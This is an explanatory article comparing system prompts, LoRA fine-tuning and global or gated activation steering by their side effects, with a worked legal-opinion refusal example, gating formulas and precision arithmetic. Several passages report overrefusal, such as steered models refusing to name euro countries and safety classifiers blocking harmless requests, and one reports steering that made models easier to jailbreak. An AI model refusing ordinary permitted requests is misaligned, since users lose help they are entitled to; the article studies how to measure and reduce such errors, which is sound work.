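# Measuring the side effects of targeted changes to language models, compared with system prompts, fine-tuning and global steering

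## Four ways to change a model's behaviour, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build assistants on these models and then adjust them, for example to make the assistant agree less readily with its users, stop giving medical advice, or write shorter answers. An intervention is any deliberate change of this sort, whether to the model or to the text that goes into it. Many interventions have a narrow purpose, but the same model produces all the assistant's answers, so a change aimed at one kind of question can also alter the answers to unrelated questions. These unwanted changes are side effects. Their size depends partly on where in the model the engineers intervene and partly on whether the intervention is always on.

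### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text given to a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The contract is legally", most of the probability might fall on "binding". The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, so a difference between two answers does not prove that an intervention had an effect.

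The model turns the prompt into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. The weights are numbers that are fixed in training and stay the same for every prompt. The activations are numbers that the model computes anew for each prompt, with one long list, or vector, per token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activation vectors has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so information from early layers survives into later ones.

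*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) lists five points where an engineer can intervene: the prompt, the numerical form of its tokens, the weights, the activations, and the decoding step that picks the next token. The four methods below act on the prompt, the weights and the activations.

### The legal-opinion example

Suppose a firm runs an assistant that receives 100,000 prompts a day. In 1,000 of them, the user asks for a legal opinion, such as "My landlord kept my deposit. Would I win if I sued?" The firm wants the assistant to decline those prompts and answer the other 99,000 as before. The 1,000 are the target case, and everything else is out of scope. If the intervention makes the assistant decline 1% of the out-of-scope prompts, it wrongly declines 990 a day, almost as many as the 1,000 it should decline.

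To test selective refusal, Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday instructions and paraphrased each so that it touched on law, health, crime, sex or hate speech, keeping the originals as a harmless sixth group. When they tried to confine a model to a single topic and have it refuse all others, hate speech was easier to separate than legal opinion. They connect this to hate speech being further in meaning from the other categories. A firm that wants to single out legal questions should expect a less precise separation from other topics.

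### A system prompt

A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage behaviours such as discussing topics factually. The firm would write something like: "If the user asks for a legal opinion, decline politely and suggest a lawyer. Answer all other questions as usual." It could have this working within a minute and undo it by deleting the two sentences.

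Those two sentences precede all 100,000 prompts, including the recipe requests, but they don't necessarily affect them all equally. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated prompting as an edit to the activations and found that a prompt changes some tokens strongly while barely affecting others. A condition written in plain words can therefore have a selective effect. But the firm has to rely on the model to apply the condition correctly, and no separate part of the system records when the model applied it.

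### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on more examples, which changes its weights. The firm would pair legal questions with polite refusals and ordinary questions with ordinary answers, then train the model on a mix of both. Afterwards, the model uses the new weights for every prompt.

Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights, at considerable cost. Many engineers use low-rank adaptation instead, a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

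W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W but far fewer free numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, the engineer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Training fewer numbers does not necessarily narrow the effects of the change, because the model uses BA when it processes every token. The change is easy to undo, however, because LoRA keeps the original W, whereas full fine-tuning overwrites it.

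### Global steering

Steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a fixed direction associated with some behaviour, and α is the strength. Global steering does this at every token of every prompt and answer, as Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) do in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. A common variant spares the user's prompt and adds the vector only to the tokens that follow it. Every answer still receives the push, so for the study of side effects the variant belongs in the same group.

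The usual way to find v is subtraction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the single word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and took the difference between the activations. Adding that difference to a model that was continuing the words "I hate you because" turned an insult into a declaration of love. One pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, however. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs:

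v = (1/N) × Σ [ a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋) ]

The sum runs over N questions p. Each question appears twice, once with an answer c₊ that shows the behaviour and once with an answer c₋ that shows its opposite, and a(·) is the activation at the answer. Because both answers follow the same question, the model's representation of the topic largely cancels, leaving mostly the behaviour. For example, if activations had two entries instead of thousands, and the refusing examples averaged (3, 1) and the complying examples (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0). The second entry is zero because the two averages match there. Adding v with a strength of 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

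Pairing the prompts is an optional refinement. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of 32 prompts that a model should decline and of 32 benign ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Their settings also show that strengths aren't comparable across models, since they steered Google's Gemma 2 9B with α = 100 and Meta's Llama 3 8B with α = 2.5. Within one model, a strength that is too low has no visible effect, and one that is too high makes the text incoherent.

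Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a list of many thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position in the list is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a language, a place or an apologetic tone. Each feature also has its own direction, which it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the vector, and an engineer can use that direction as v. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten features that were active far more often when the model refused. A feature can also serve as a detector, because its value rises when the topic is present. Not every concept has a feature that isolates it, though. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, left SAEs out of their experiments, citing evidence that the features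 depend heavily on the training data and often fail to isolate refusal.

For the firm, global steering would mean building a refusal vector and adding it on every prompt, which can make the model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues added such a vector to a small Qwen model and asked it to name two countries that use the euro, it replied that it could not help. Joad and colleagues tested more specialised vectors for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including unqualified professional advice. The eleven directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical), but steering along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. A vector made from legal refusals would therefore probably make the firm's assistant decline unrelated requests, such as requests for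 recipes, in the style of a legal refusal.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this by writing both weight changes and steering as an addition Δh to a layer's output. For LoRA the addition is m·BAh, and for a steering vector it is m·v, where m is the strength. The LoRA term contains h, the activation that the prompt produced, so training can in principle make the term large on legal questions and close to zero on recipes. The steering term does not contain h, so it adds the same vector whatever the user asks.

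### A targeted intervention

A targeted intervention puts a check in front of the change. The check is the gate, and with steering the formula becomes

h′ = h + g·αv

where g is 1 when the gate finds the target case and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues compute g by comparing the activations with a second vector that stands for the topic, one of several possible designs. The firm would set the gate to detect requests for a legal opinion and put the refusal vector behind it.

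When g stays at 0, h′ equals h exactly, so the assistant gives the same answer as the unchanged model. System prompts and weight updates don't guarantee this. On an out-of-scope prompt, side effects come only from false firings, when the gate switches the intervention on by mistake and it applies at full strength.

The firm could also gate methods other than a steering vector. A classifier could pick out the legal prompts and add the system-prompt text only to those, or apply a set of LoRA matrices only for them. An experiment that compares a gated steering vector with an ungated system prompt therefore varies two things at once, and a difference in side effects may come from the gate, the vector or both.

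### What counts as a side effect

Goyal and Daumé judge an intervention on two scales. Efficacy is how well it produces the wanted change in the target case. Specificity is how well it preserves everything else; researchers who edit single facts in a model call the same property locality. To put a number on specificity, they take some measure m, such as accuracy on a test, and subtract its value for the original model M from its value for the changed model M′:

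Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

If higher scores are better, a negative Δ means harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates efficacy from side effects in the same way but subtracts in the opposite order, so its positive numbers mean harm.

A side effect is a change in behaviour on out-of-scope prompts, or an unintended change on in-scope prompts. It can be an improvement. If the firm's intervention makes recipe answers clearer, that is still a side effect because the firm did not plan it, and the firm would want to know about it.

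In-scope side effects are easy to overlook because the intended change is present and the number of refusals looks right. The assistant might decline the landlord question but scold the user for asking, or decline all of a mixed request when only half of it was legal. Xu and colleagues usefully distinguish preference, the pull towards the target behaviour, from utility, the ability to produce a coherent answer to the request at all. In their example of a restaurant review, preference is whether the review praises or pans the food, and utility is whether it is a readable review of a restaurant. To measure the two separately, they assume that the probability of an answer is the product of a utility term and a preference term, and that favourable and unfavourable versions of the answer have the same utility. Dividing one version's probability by the other's then cancels utility and leaves preference.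 A strong intervention could well break this simplifying assumption, but the distinction between preference and utility doesn't depend on it.

People often use one name for three kinds of damage outside a change's intended scope. First, answers to unrelated prompts may change. For example, a reply about pasta may become shorter or more guarded while remaining correct. Second, answers to closely related prompts may change, so that the assistant will no longer say what "tort" means, for example. Third, the model may lose general ability and get more sums or facts wrong. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily these are confused. It defines specificity as little spillover into unrelated behaviours, but then describes a highly specific method as one that does little harm to general capabilities.

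A model can keep its abilities while its answers on unrelated topics change a lot. Turner and colleagues built a steering vector for the topic of weddings. The steered model predicted the next words of existing text unrelated to weddings about as well as before. But when the model wrote freely, adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. The two tests used different layers, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why a steady test score is poor evidence that the answers are unchanged. A behaviour can also change without producing an error that a test could catch. Ong and colleagues give the example of a model that also comes across as less expert when steered to be concise.

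Damage to closely related answers must be checked separately, because a model's internal representations of neighbouring behaviours overlap. Goyal and Daumé studied overrefusal, the habit of declining harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The neighbouring behaviour to protect is refusing requests that really are dangerous. The steering methods they tested reduced overrefusal and largely preserved both general ability and refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, but they made the models substantially easier to jailbreak, or trick into complying through specially written prompts. Testing only plainly worded harmful requests had missed this damage. In the firm's case, the neighbours are requests to define a legal term, summarise a contract or write a courtroom scene, and the firm would have to test them in unusual phrasings as well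 as ordinary ones.

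## How a targeted intervention decides when to act

Most of the design work in a targeted intervention goes into the gate, which determines when the intervention acts. Methods that gate steering vectors are usually compared with Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues developed to make models refuse selectively. Other designs differ in what the gate checks, how often it checks, and whether it can apply the intervention at partial strength.

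### Conditional Activation Steering

CAST pairs a refusal vector v, which Lee and colleagues call the behaviour vector, with a condition vector c for the kind of prompt that should trigger refusal.

To build v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, and they averaged the activations over the opening words. To build c, they had a language model write 4,050 prompts across 45 categories of harm, paired each with a random Alpaca instruction, and averaged the activations over every token of the prompt to capture it as a whole.

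Principal component analysis then extracts a separate vector for each layer by finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. Since half the examples are harmful and half harmless, that direction should mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

When a prompt arrives, the software computes

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the projection of the activation onto the condition vector, meaning the part of h that lies along c:

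proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

The function sim is cosine similarity. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. The function f compares the similarity with a threshold θ and returns 1 or 0, so it is the g in the general formula. In practice, Lee and colleagues applied a squashing function (tanh) to the projection before the comparison, which made the values more predictable.

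Because the threshold has no natural value, a grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances missed targets against false firings. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, the best combination was layer 7 with a gate that opens when the similarity is below 0.048. Useful thresholds for detecting harmful prompts were between 0 and 0.1 for that model, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, which is built on a model from Mistral. A firm that changes its underlying model therefore has to calibrate the gate again. It may also want a stricter threshold than this search would produce, because the search used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while only 1% of the firm's traffic is in scope.

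CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the software adds v at every later step. The single check takes little compute, and adding v throughout the answer prevents a refusal from lapsing halfway through. But because CAST doesn't check again, it can't adjust to anything in the answer or stop adding v after a false positive.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not used to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

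| Model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, ungated | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unchanged | Harmless, ungated | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
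| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Without a gate, the refusal vector made the models nearly useless for ordinary requests. With a gate, the smaller Qwen model refused 11 of the 500 harmless prompts instead of 482. Zephyr did worst, going from 1 wrongful refusal to 34. The gate also failed to trigger on some harmful prompts, so six of the seven models refused fewer of them than under ungated steering.

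These figures count refusals, so they miss false firings that didn't cause one. On Danube, the ungated vector made the model refuse only 46% of harmless prompts. If false firings caused refusals at the same rate, the 1.2-point rise in refusals would mean the gate opened on about 2.6% of harmless prompts. The test was also fairly easy for the gate, because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to derive c, and few everyday instructions resemble a request for help with a crime.

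The firm could also combine conditions, refusing prompts that match either a legal or a medical condition vector, or reverse the comparison to refuse every prompt that is not about cooking. Opposing rules work less well together. When Lee and colleagues removed refusals for some topics while adding them for others, the added refusals became less reliable.

### Gates built from SAE features

A sparse autoencoder can supply both the detector and the change. Let z be the value of a feature at some token, d its direction, and z′ the value that the engineer wants instead. The edit is then

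h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

If z′ equals z, the activation stays the same because, after changing the feature, the software adds back the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, includes this step explicitly in its formula. Without it, the software would replace h with an imperfect copy at every token of every prompt.

Setting a feature to a fixed high value everywhere is still global steering, because it adds the concept where it was absent. The edit is targeted if the software changes the feature only where it is already active. Removing a concept by setting its feature to zero is automatically targeted, because the edit changes nothing where the feature is already zero.

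It is hard to decide when a feature counts as active. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress a small model's knowledge of biological weapons. An earlier method forced the relevant features to a negative value whenever they rose above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues report that at most 19% of features ever reached exactly zero in their data, so this method intervened too often. That result is strange, because a sparse autoencoder is designed to keep nearly all its features at zero, and it may be peculiar to their set-up. Still, raising the threshold is a sensible precaution against responding to weak, accidental activity.

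Gating each feature did not prevent accuracy from falling on unrelated subjects. With the higher threshold, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on unrelated school and college subjects also fell, from 57.1% to 55.2%. A variant used the biology features only as a detector and changed a single feature associated with refusal. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions further, to 27.2%, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 53.5%.

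One likely reason is that a single token says little about the topic. A feature for viruses may respond to one word in a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore made the decision for the whole text. They computed the share of its tokens on which at least one selected feature was active:

ρ(x) = (tokens with an active target feature) / (all tokens)

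The gate opens when ρ(x) exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on encyclopaedia text, so the gate opens on about one in twenty such passages. When the gate stays closed, every feature keeps its value.

On questions that the unchanged model always answered correctly, the whole-text gate cut accuracy on hazardous biology to 29.6% while keeping 99.3% on general subjects. The earlier rule, which acts on any token with an active feature, cut accuracy on the hazardous questions only to 59.2%, with similar accuracy on the general ones (99.0%). The two methods also chose their features differently, so the gate may not explain all of the difference.

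### Gates outside the model

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, a system that corrects a model without changing its weights or activations. SERAC stores each correction in a list, for example that the prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson. For every new question, a small scope classifier, separate from the original model, estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise, a second model receives the question and the correction most likely to apply, and answers instead.

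In one test, SERAC held ten corrections at once, and the out-of-scope questions closely resembled them. For instance, one correction was about the type of a navy ship, and an out-of-scope question was about the type of another. SERAC gave the desired answer to 91.3% of in-scope questions and changed 2.8% of the out-of-scope answers. For fine-tuning on the same corrections, the figures were 32.1% and 10.9%.

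Because the gate is a separate part, Mitchell and colleagues could measure its errors directly. The scope classifier was right on 99.6% of unrelated questions and 96.7% of similar ones. In a fact-checking test, those figures were 99.3% and 70.6%. Many claims in that dataset differ only in a quantity, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000, and a classifier can easily lose that difference when it compresses a sentence into a short vector. The firm could have a similar problem with "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" and "What is a deposit?"

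A false firing in SERAC is also harmful, because the second model replaces the whole answer. On the ship-style questions, that model scored 12% on unrelated out-of-scope inputs and 4% on similar ones.

A gate can also take its condition in plain words. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, corrected a sentiment classifier with rules such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The rule should apply to a review that calls the tacos the bomb, but not to a report of a bomb in a restaurant. One part of the model estimates the probability g that the condition holds, and another works out what the answer would be if the rule applied. The output is a mixture:

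output = g × (answer under the rule) + (1 − g) × (original answer)

On restaurant reviews that rated the food and the service differently, the patched model followed an applicable rule 79.6% of the time and kept its original label on 99.4% of the reviews where no rule applied. With the same rule in the prompt instead, the figures were 55.7% and 97.6%. The model was T5, which is much worse at following written instructions than a current assistant, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of patching.

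### Exact and approximate inaction

When the gate in CAST or SERAC is closed, the original computation is unchanged. Murty and colleagues' patches can only approximate this, because g is a probability and the patched answer always has some weight in the output. If the original model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, the rule implies 0%, and g is 0.02, the mixture gives 88.2%. The label is still "positive", so a test that compares only labels would miss the drop of 1.8 percentage points.

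*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) presents DSAS, a method that uses a graded gate to set the strength of steering. It trains a simple classifier at each layer on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. At every token, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the steering by that number, so a token that scores 0.03 receives 3% of the full steering.

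They illustrated the effect by steering a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the unchanged model wrote about an old man in a forest with two sons. Under ungated steering, the model drifted into computer code. With DSAS, it still wrote a good story even though the overall strength was twice as high, but the story changed to one about an old man with many children whom he loved very much.

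The main experiment with DSAS aimed to reduce toxic language. Each method used the strength that removed the most toxicity while keeping two measures of general ability within fixed limits. These were perplexity on Wikipedia, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. On a small Qwen model, ungated steering lowered toxicity from 25.5% to 13.7%, and adding DSAS lowered it to 8.6%. Perplexity rose from 13.65 to 14.27 without the gate and to 14.16 with it, while MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8% to 60.0% without the gate and to 59.8% with it. At these settings, the gate made steering more effective against toxicity, with side effects of about the same size. At equal toxicity, the gated versions did less harm to both measures.

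In the same experiment, CAST barely changed Gemma 2 2B's perplexity (from 14.81 to 14.83) or MMLU score (from 53.08% to 53.07%), but it lowered toxicity only from 18.5% to 14.1%. DSAS lowered toxicity to 3.5%, but also lowered MMLU by 1.3 points. CAST's gate prevents side effects only on prompts for which it stays closed, and on the small Qwen model CAST raised perplexity to 14.28, as much as ungated steering did.

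A graded gate is especially vulnerable to a weak classifier. If the classifier can't tell wanted from unwanted text, its output stays near 0.5 and every prompt receives about half the steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, since the method falls back to ordinary steering instead of failing outright. But it is a bad way to fail if the goal is to limit side effects, because the intervention becomes global without any obvious sign. In the banana test, they took the reasonable precaution of skipping layers where the classifier was less than 75% accurate.

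*AlphaSteer* (2025) is designed to leave benign activations almost unchanged without a separate gate. It learns a matrix Δ and adds Δh to the activation h, under a constraint that keeps Δh close to zero for a collection of benign activations. How well this protects a new benign prompt depends on how closely its activations resemble those in the collection.

A push can vary in size and still be exactly zero when the gate is closed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes activation capping, which is meant to keep a model in its usual assistant character. It sets a floor τ on the activation's component along a direction v associated with that character. For a v of length 1, the rule amounts to

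h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

The intervention leaves activations above the floor, τ, unchanged and raises those below it just to τ. The floor is the 25th percentile of a large sample that included role-play, and this value is also roughly the average for ordinary assistant answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half would fall below the floor, so the intervention could act often even though it changes nothing above the floor.

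The floor can also be wrong for a whole group of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal state is below the English floor, capping would alter ordinary answers in that language.

### Limiting the change after the gate opens

Most gates apply the whole steering vector once they open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each neuron, by which they mean a single entry of the activation vector:

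h′ = h + α g (m_sep ⊙ m_post) ⊙ v

The token-level gate g comes from CAST or DSAS. The two masks m are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m_sep is fixed in advance and keeps only neurons whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. The mask m_post changes at every step. Each neuron has one bell curve fitted to its values on wanted text and another fitted to its values on unwanted text, and m_post keeps the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve.

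On Gemma 3 4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS plus the neuron gates. Fereidouni and colleagues also chose strengths that kept the loss of ability within a fixed limit, and the benefit again appeared as a stronger effect. Perplexity was 16.06 without steering, 15.76 with DSAS alone and 16.54 with the neuron gates added. The average probability the model gave to the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 without steering to 0.573 with DSAS alone and 0.569 with the gates added.

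The neuron gates treat wanted and unwanted text as equally common, a limitation that Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge. Under this assumption, steering is justified when a neuron's value is even slightly more likely under the unwanted curve than under the wanted one. If only 1% of the text reaching the gate were unwanted, then by Bayes' rule the value would have to be 99 times as likely under the unwanted curve to justify steering.

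### Checking per prompt, per token or per conversation

Checking once per prompt suits the legal-opinion example because it is usually clear from the request whether it is in scope. The gate can use the whole prompt as context, and if it stays closed, the intervention leaves the entire answer unchanged. A single check fails when the behaviour first appears in the answer, for instance when a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord and the assistant volunteers a view on who would win in court.

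A per-token gate can open for that sentence and close again afterwards, but it has many more chances to open wrongly. If it did so on one token in 1,000, independently each time, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one error. The model uses the activations of earlier tokens when it computes later ones, so a single error can change the rest of an answer even if the gate never opens again.

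Per-token gates also tend to lack memory. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, point out that a gate which looks only at the current token can't distinguish a momentary dip from a sustained drift away from the desired behaviour. Their alternative keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short:

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t

e_t is the shortfall at token t, and β sets how quickly the influence of earlier shortfalls on the average fades. With β at 0.1, one token that falls short by 1 raises the average from 0 to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. The probability of steering depends on both the current shortfall and this average, so a lasting drift receives more steering than a brief dip. However, Eshraghi and colleagues calibrate their gates to steer a chosen share of tokens. This limits steering within answers that need it,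 but the firm would still need another gate to find the legal questions.

Some requests only make sense in the context of the conversation. "And what if he still won't pay?" is a legal question if the previous message was about a landlord. A gate that reads the whole conversation can detect this, but if it then stays open, the assistant may refuse a pasta recipe the user asks for next. A gate based on a share of tokens can also miss a legal question, because a 30-token question at the end of a 2,000-token chat about cooking makes up only 1.5% of the text. The firm could reduce both problems by having the gate read only the last few messages and decide again for each answer, but it might then miss a follow-up that depends on something said much earlier.

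## How often the intervention acts on the wrong prompts

Any gate can make two kinds of mistake: staying closed on a prompt in the target case, or opening on a prompt outside it. Suppose the firm's gate catches 90% of the 1,000 requests for a legal opinion that arrive each day, and misfires on 2% of the other 99,000 prompts. A day's traffic then divides as follows:

| | Gate fires | Gate stays closed |
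|---|---|---|
| Target case | 900 hits | 100 misses |
| Out of scope | 1,980 false firings | 97,020 correctly left alone |

Four rates describe this table:

- The hit rate is the share of target prompts on which the gate fires, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate.
- The miss rate is the rest of the target prompts, here 10%.
- The false-firing rate is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the gate fires, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Its usual name is the false-positive rate.
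- Trigger precision is the share of all firings that fall on target prompts, here 900 of 2,880, or 31%.

So a gate with a false-firing rate of only 2% would still be wrong in 69% of the cases where it acts.

### Precision depends on the traffic

Let b be the share of target prompts in the traffic (the base rate), H the hit rate and F the false-firing rate. Out of N prompts, bN are in the target case and the gate fires on bNH of them. The other (1 − b)N are out of scope and the gate fires on (1 − b)NF of those. Dividing the correct firings by all firings cancels N:

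precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

With b = 0.01, H = 0.9 and F = 0.02, this gives a precision of 0.009 / 0.0288, or 31%. If the firm cuts the false-firing rate to 0.1%, the gate misfires 99 times a day instead of 1,980, and precision rises to 90%. Raising the hit rate helps far less, since even a gate that caught every legal question would have a precision of only 34% if it still misfired on 2% of the rest.

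Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that are in scope, so a precision figure means little without it. If legal questions fell to 0.1% of traffic, the better gate would fire correctly about 90 times a day and wrongly about 100 times, and its precision would drop from 90% to 47%. On a legal-advice site where half the prompts are in scope, even the gate with 2% false firings would have a precision of 98%.

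### Choosing a threshold

Many gates compare a score with a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-firing rate. A common way to choose is to maximise the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false firings + misses)

The result depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. Suppose the firm can choose between a loose threshold and a strict one:

| | Loose | Strict |
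|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-firing rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| F1 on 1,000 target and 1,000 other prompts | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| F1 on the firm's traffic | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The loose threshold does better on the balanced test because it causes only 20 false firings there, against 1,980 in a day's real traffic. Lee and colleagues built their legal-opinion condition from 700 legal prompts and 3,500 from other categories, repeating the legal ones five times to balance the two groups. This is a reasonable way to find a direction in the activations, but a threshold chosen on the same data is tuned for traffic in which half the prompts are legal questions.

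A limit on the false-firing rate can also be too loose when the target is rare. *REACT* (2026) describes a gate for steering a model's chain of thought. The gate's threshold is set on 90 harmful and 90 benign prompts, to catch as many of the harmful ones as possible while misfiring on at most 5% of the benign ones. A gate qualifies if it catches at least 60% of the harmful prompts. On the firm's traffic, a gate that only just met both standards would fire correctly 600 times a day and wrongly 4,950 times, a precision of 11%.

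Developers of deployed classifiers set tighter limits and check them on more realistic prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction. The developers maximised the hit rate subject to several caps. One cap allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. For the system's successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), they calibrated the main classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The firm could calibrate its gate on its own traffic in the same way, but it would need thousands of prompts, because a gate that misfires on 0.1% of prompts would misfire only 0.5 times on average in a test of 500.

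Another option is to weight each kind of error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, giving the most weight to misfires on ordinary, unrelated prompts.

### How much damage a false firing does

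The harm from a loose gate also depends on what happens when it opens. If d is the average damage per false firing, the expected damage per prompt is

collateral change = (1 − b) × F × d

Suppose the firm scores a wrongful refusal as 1 unit of damage, because the user loses the whole answer, and an unnecessary line suggesting a lawyer, placed below a normal answer, as 0.05. A gate that wrongly triggers a refusal on 0.1% of prompts does 99 × 1 = 99 units of damage a day. A gate that wrongly adds the line on 2% of prompts does the same damage, 1,980 × 0.05 = 99 units. With the milder action, the firm can accept a gate that misfires 20 times as often, and a looser gate will usually miss fewer legal questions. The firm must still check that the milder action is enough, since a line about lawyers doesn't stop the assistant from giving a legal opinion.

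Cunningham and colleagues use this trade-off within a single system. A low-compute check on the model's activations screens all queries and sends about 5.5% of them to a more accurate classifier. The two together make the final decision, and the system refuses about 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage can have a higher false-positive rate because it escalates queries instead of refusing them.

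Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that were deliberately broad, but the intervention they triggered was fairly mild. At launch, when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

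A false positive can do more damage in some settings than in others. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test run through Anthropic's coding tool, each blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus. Where several AI agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* puts false positives below 0.1% for Anthropic's newer defences against copying, but notes that customers may have to pay for blocked legitimate requests.

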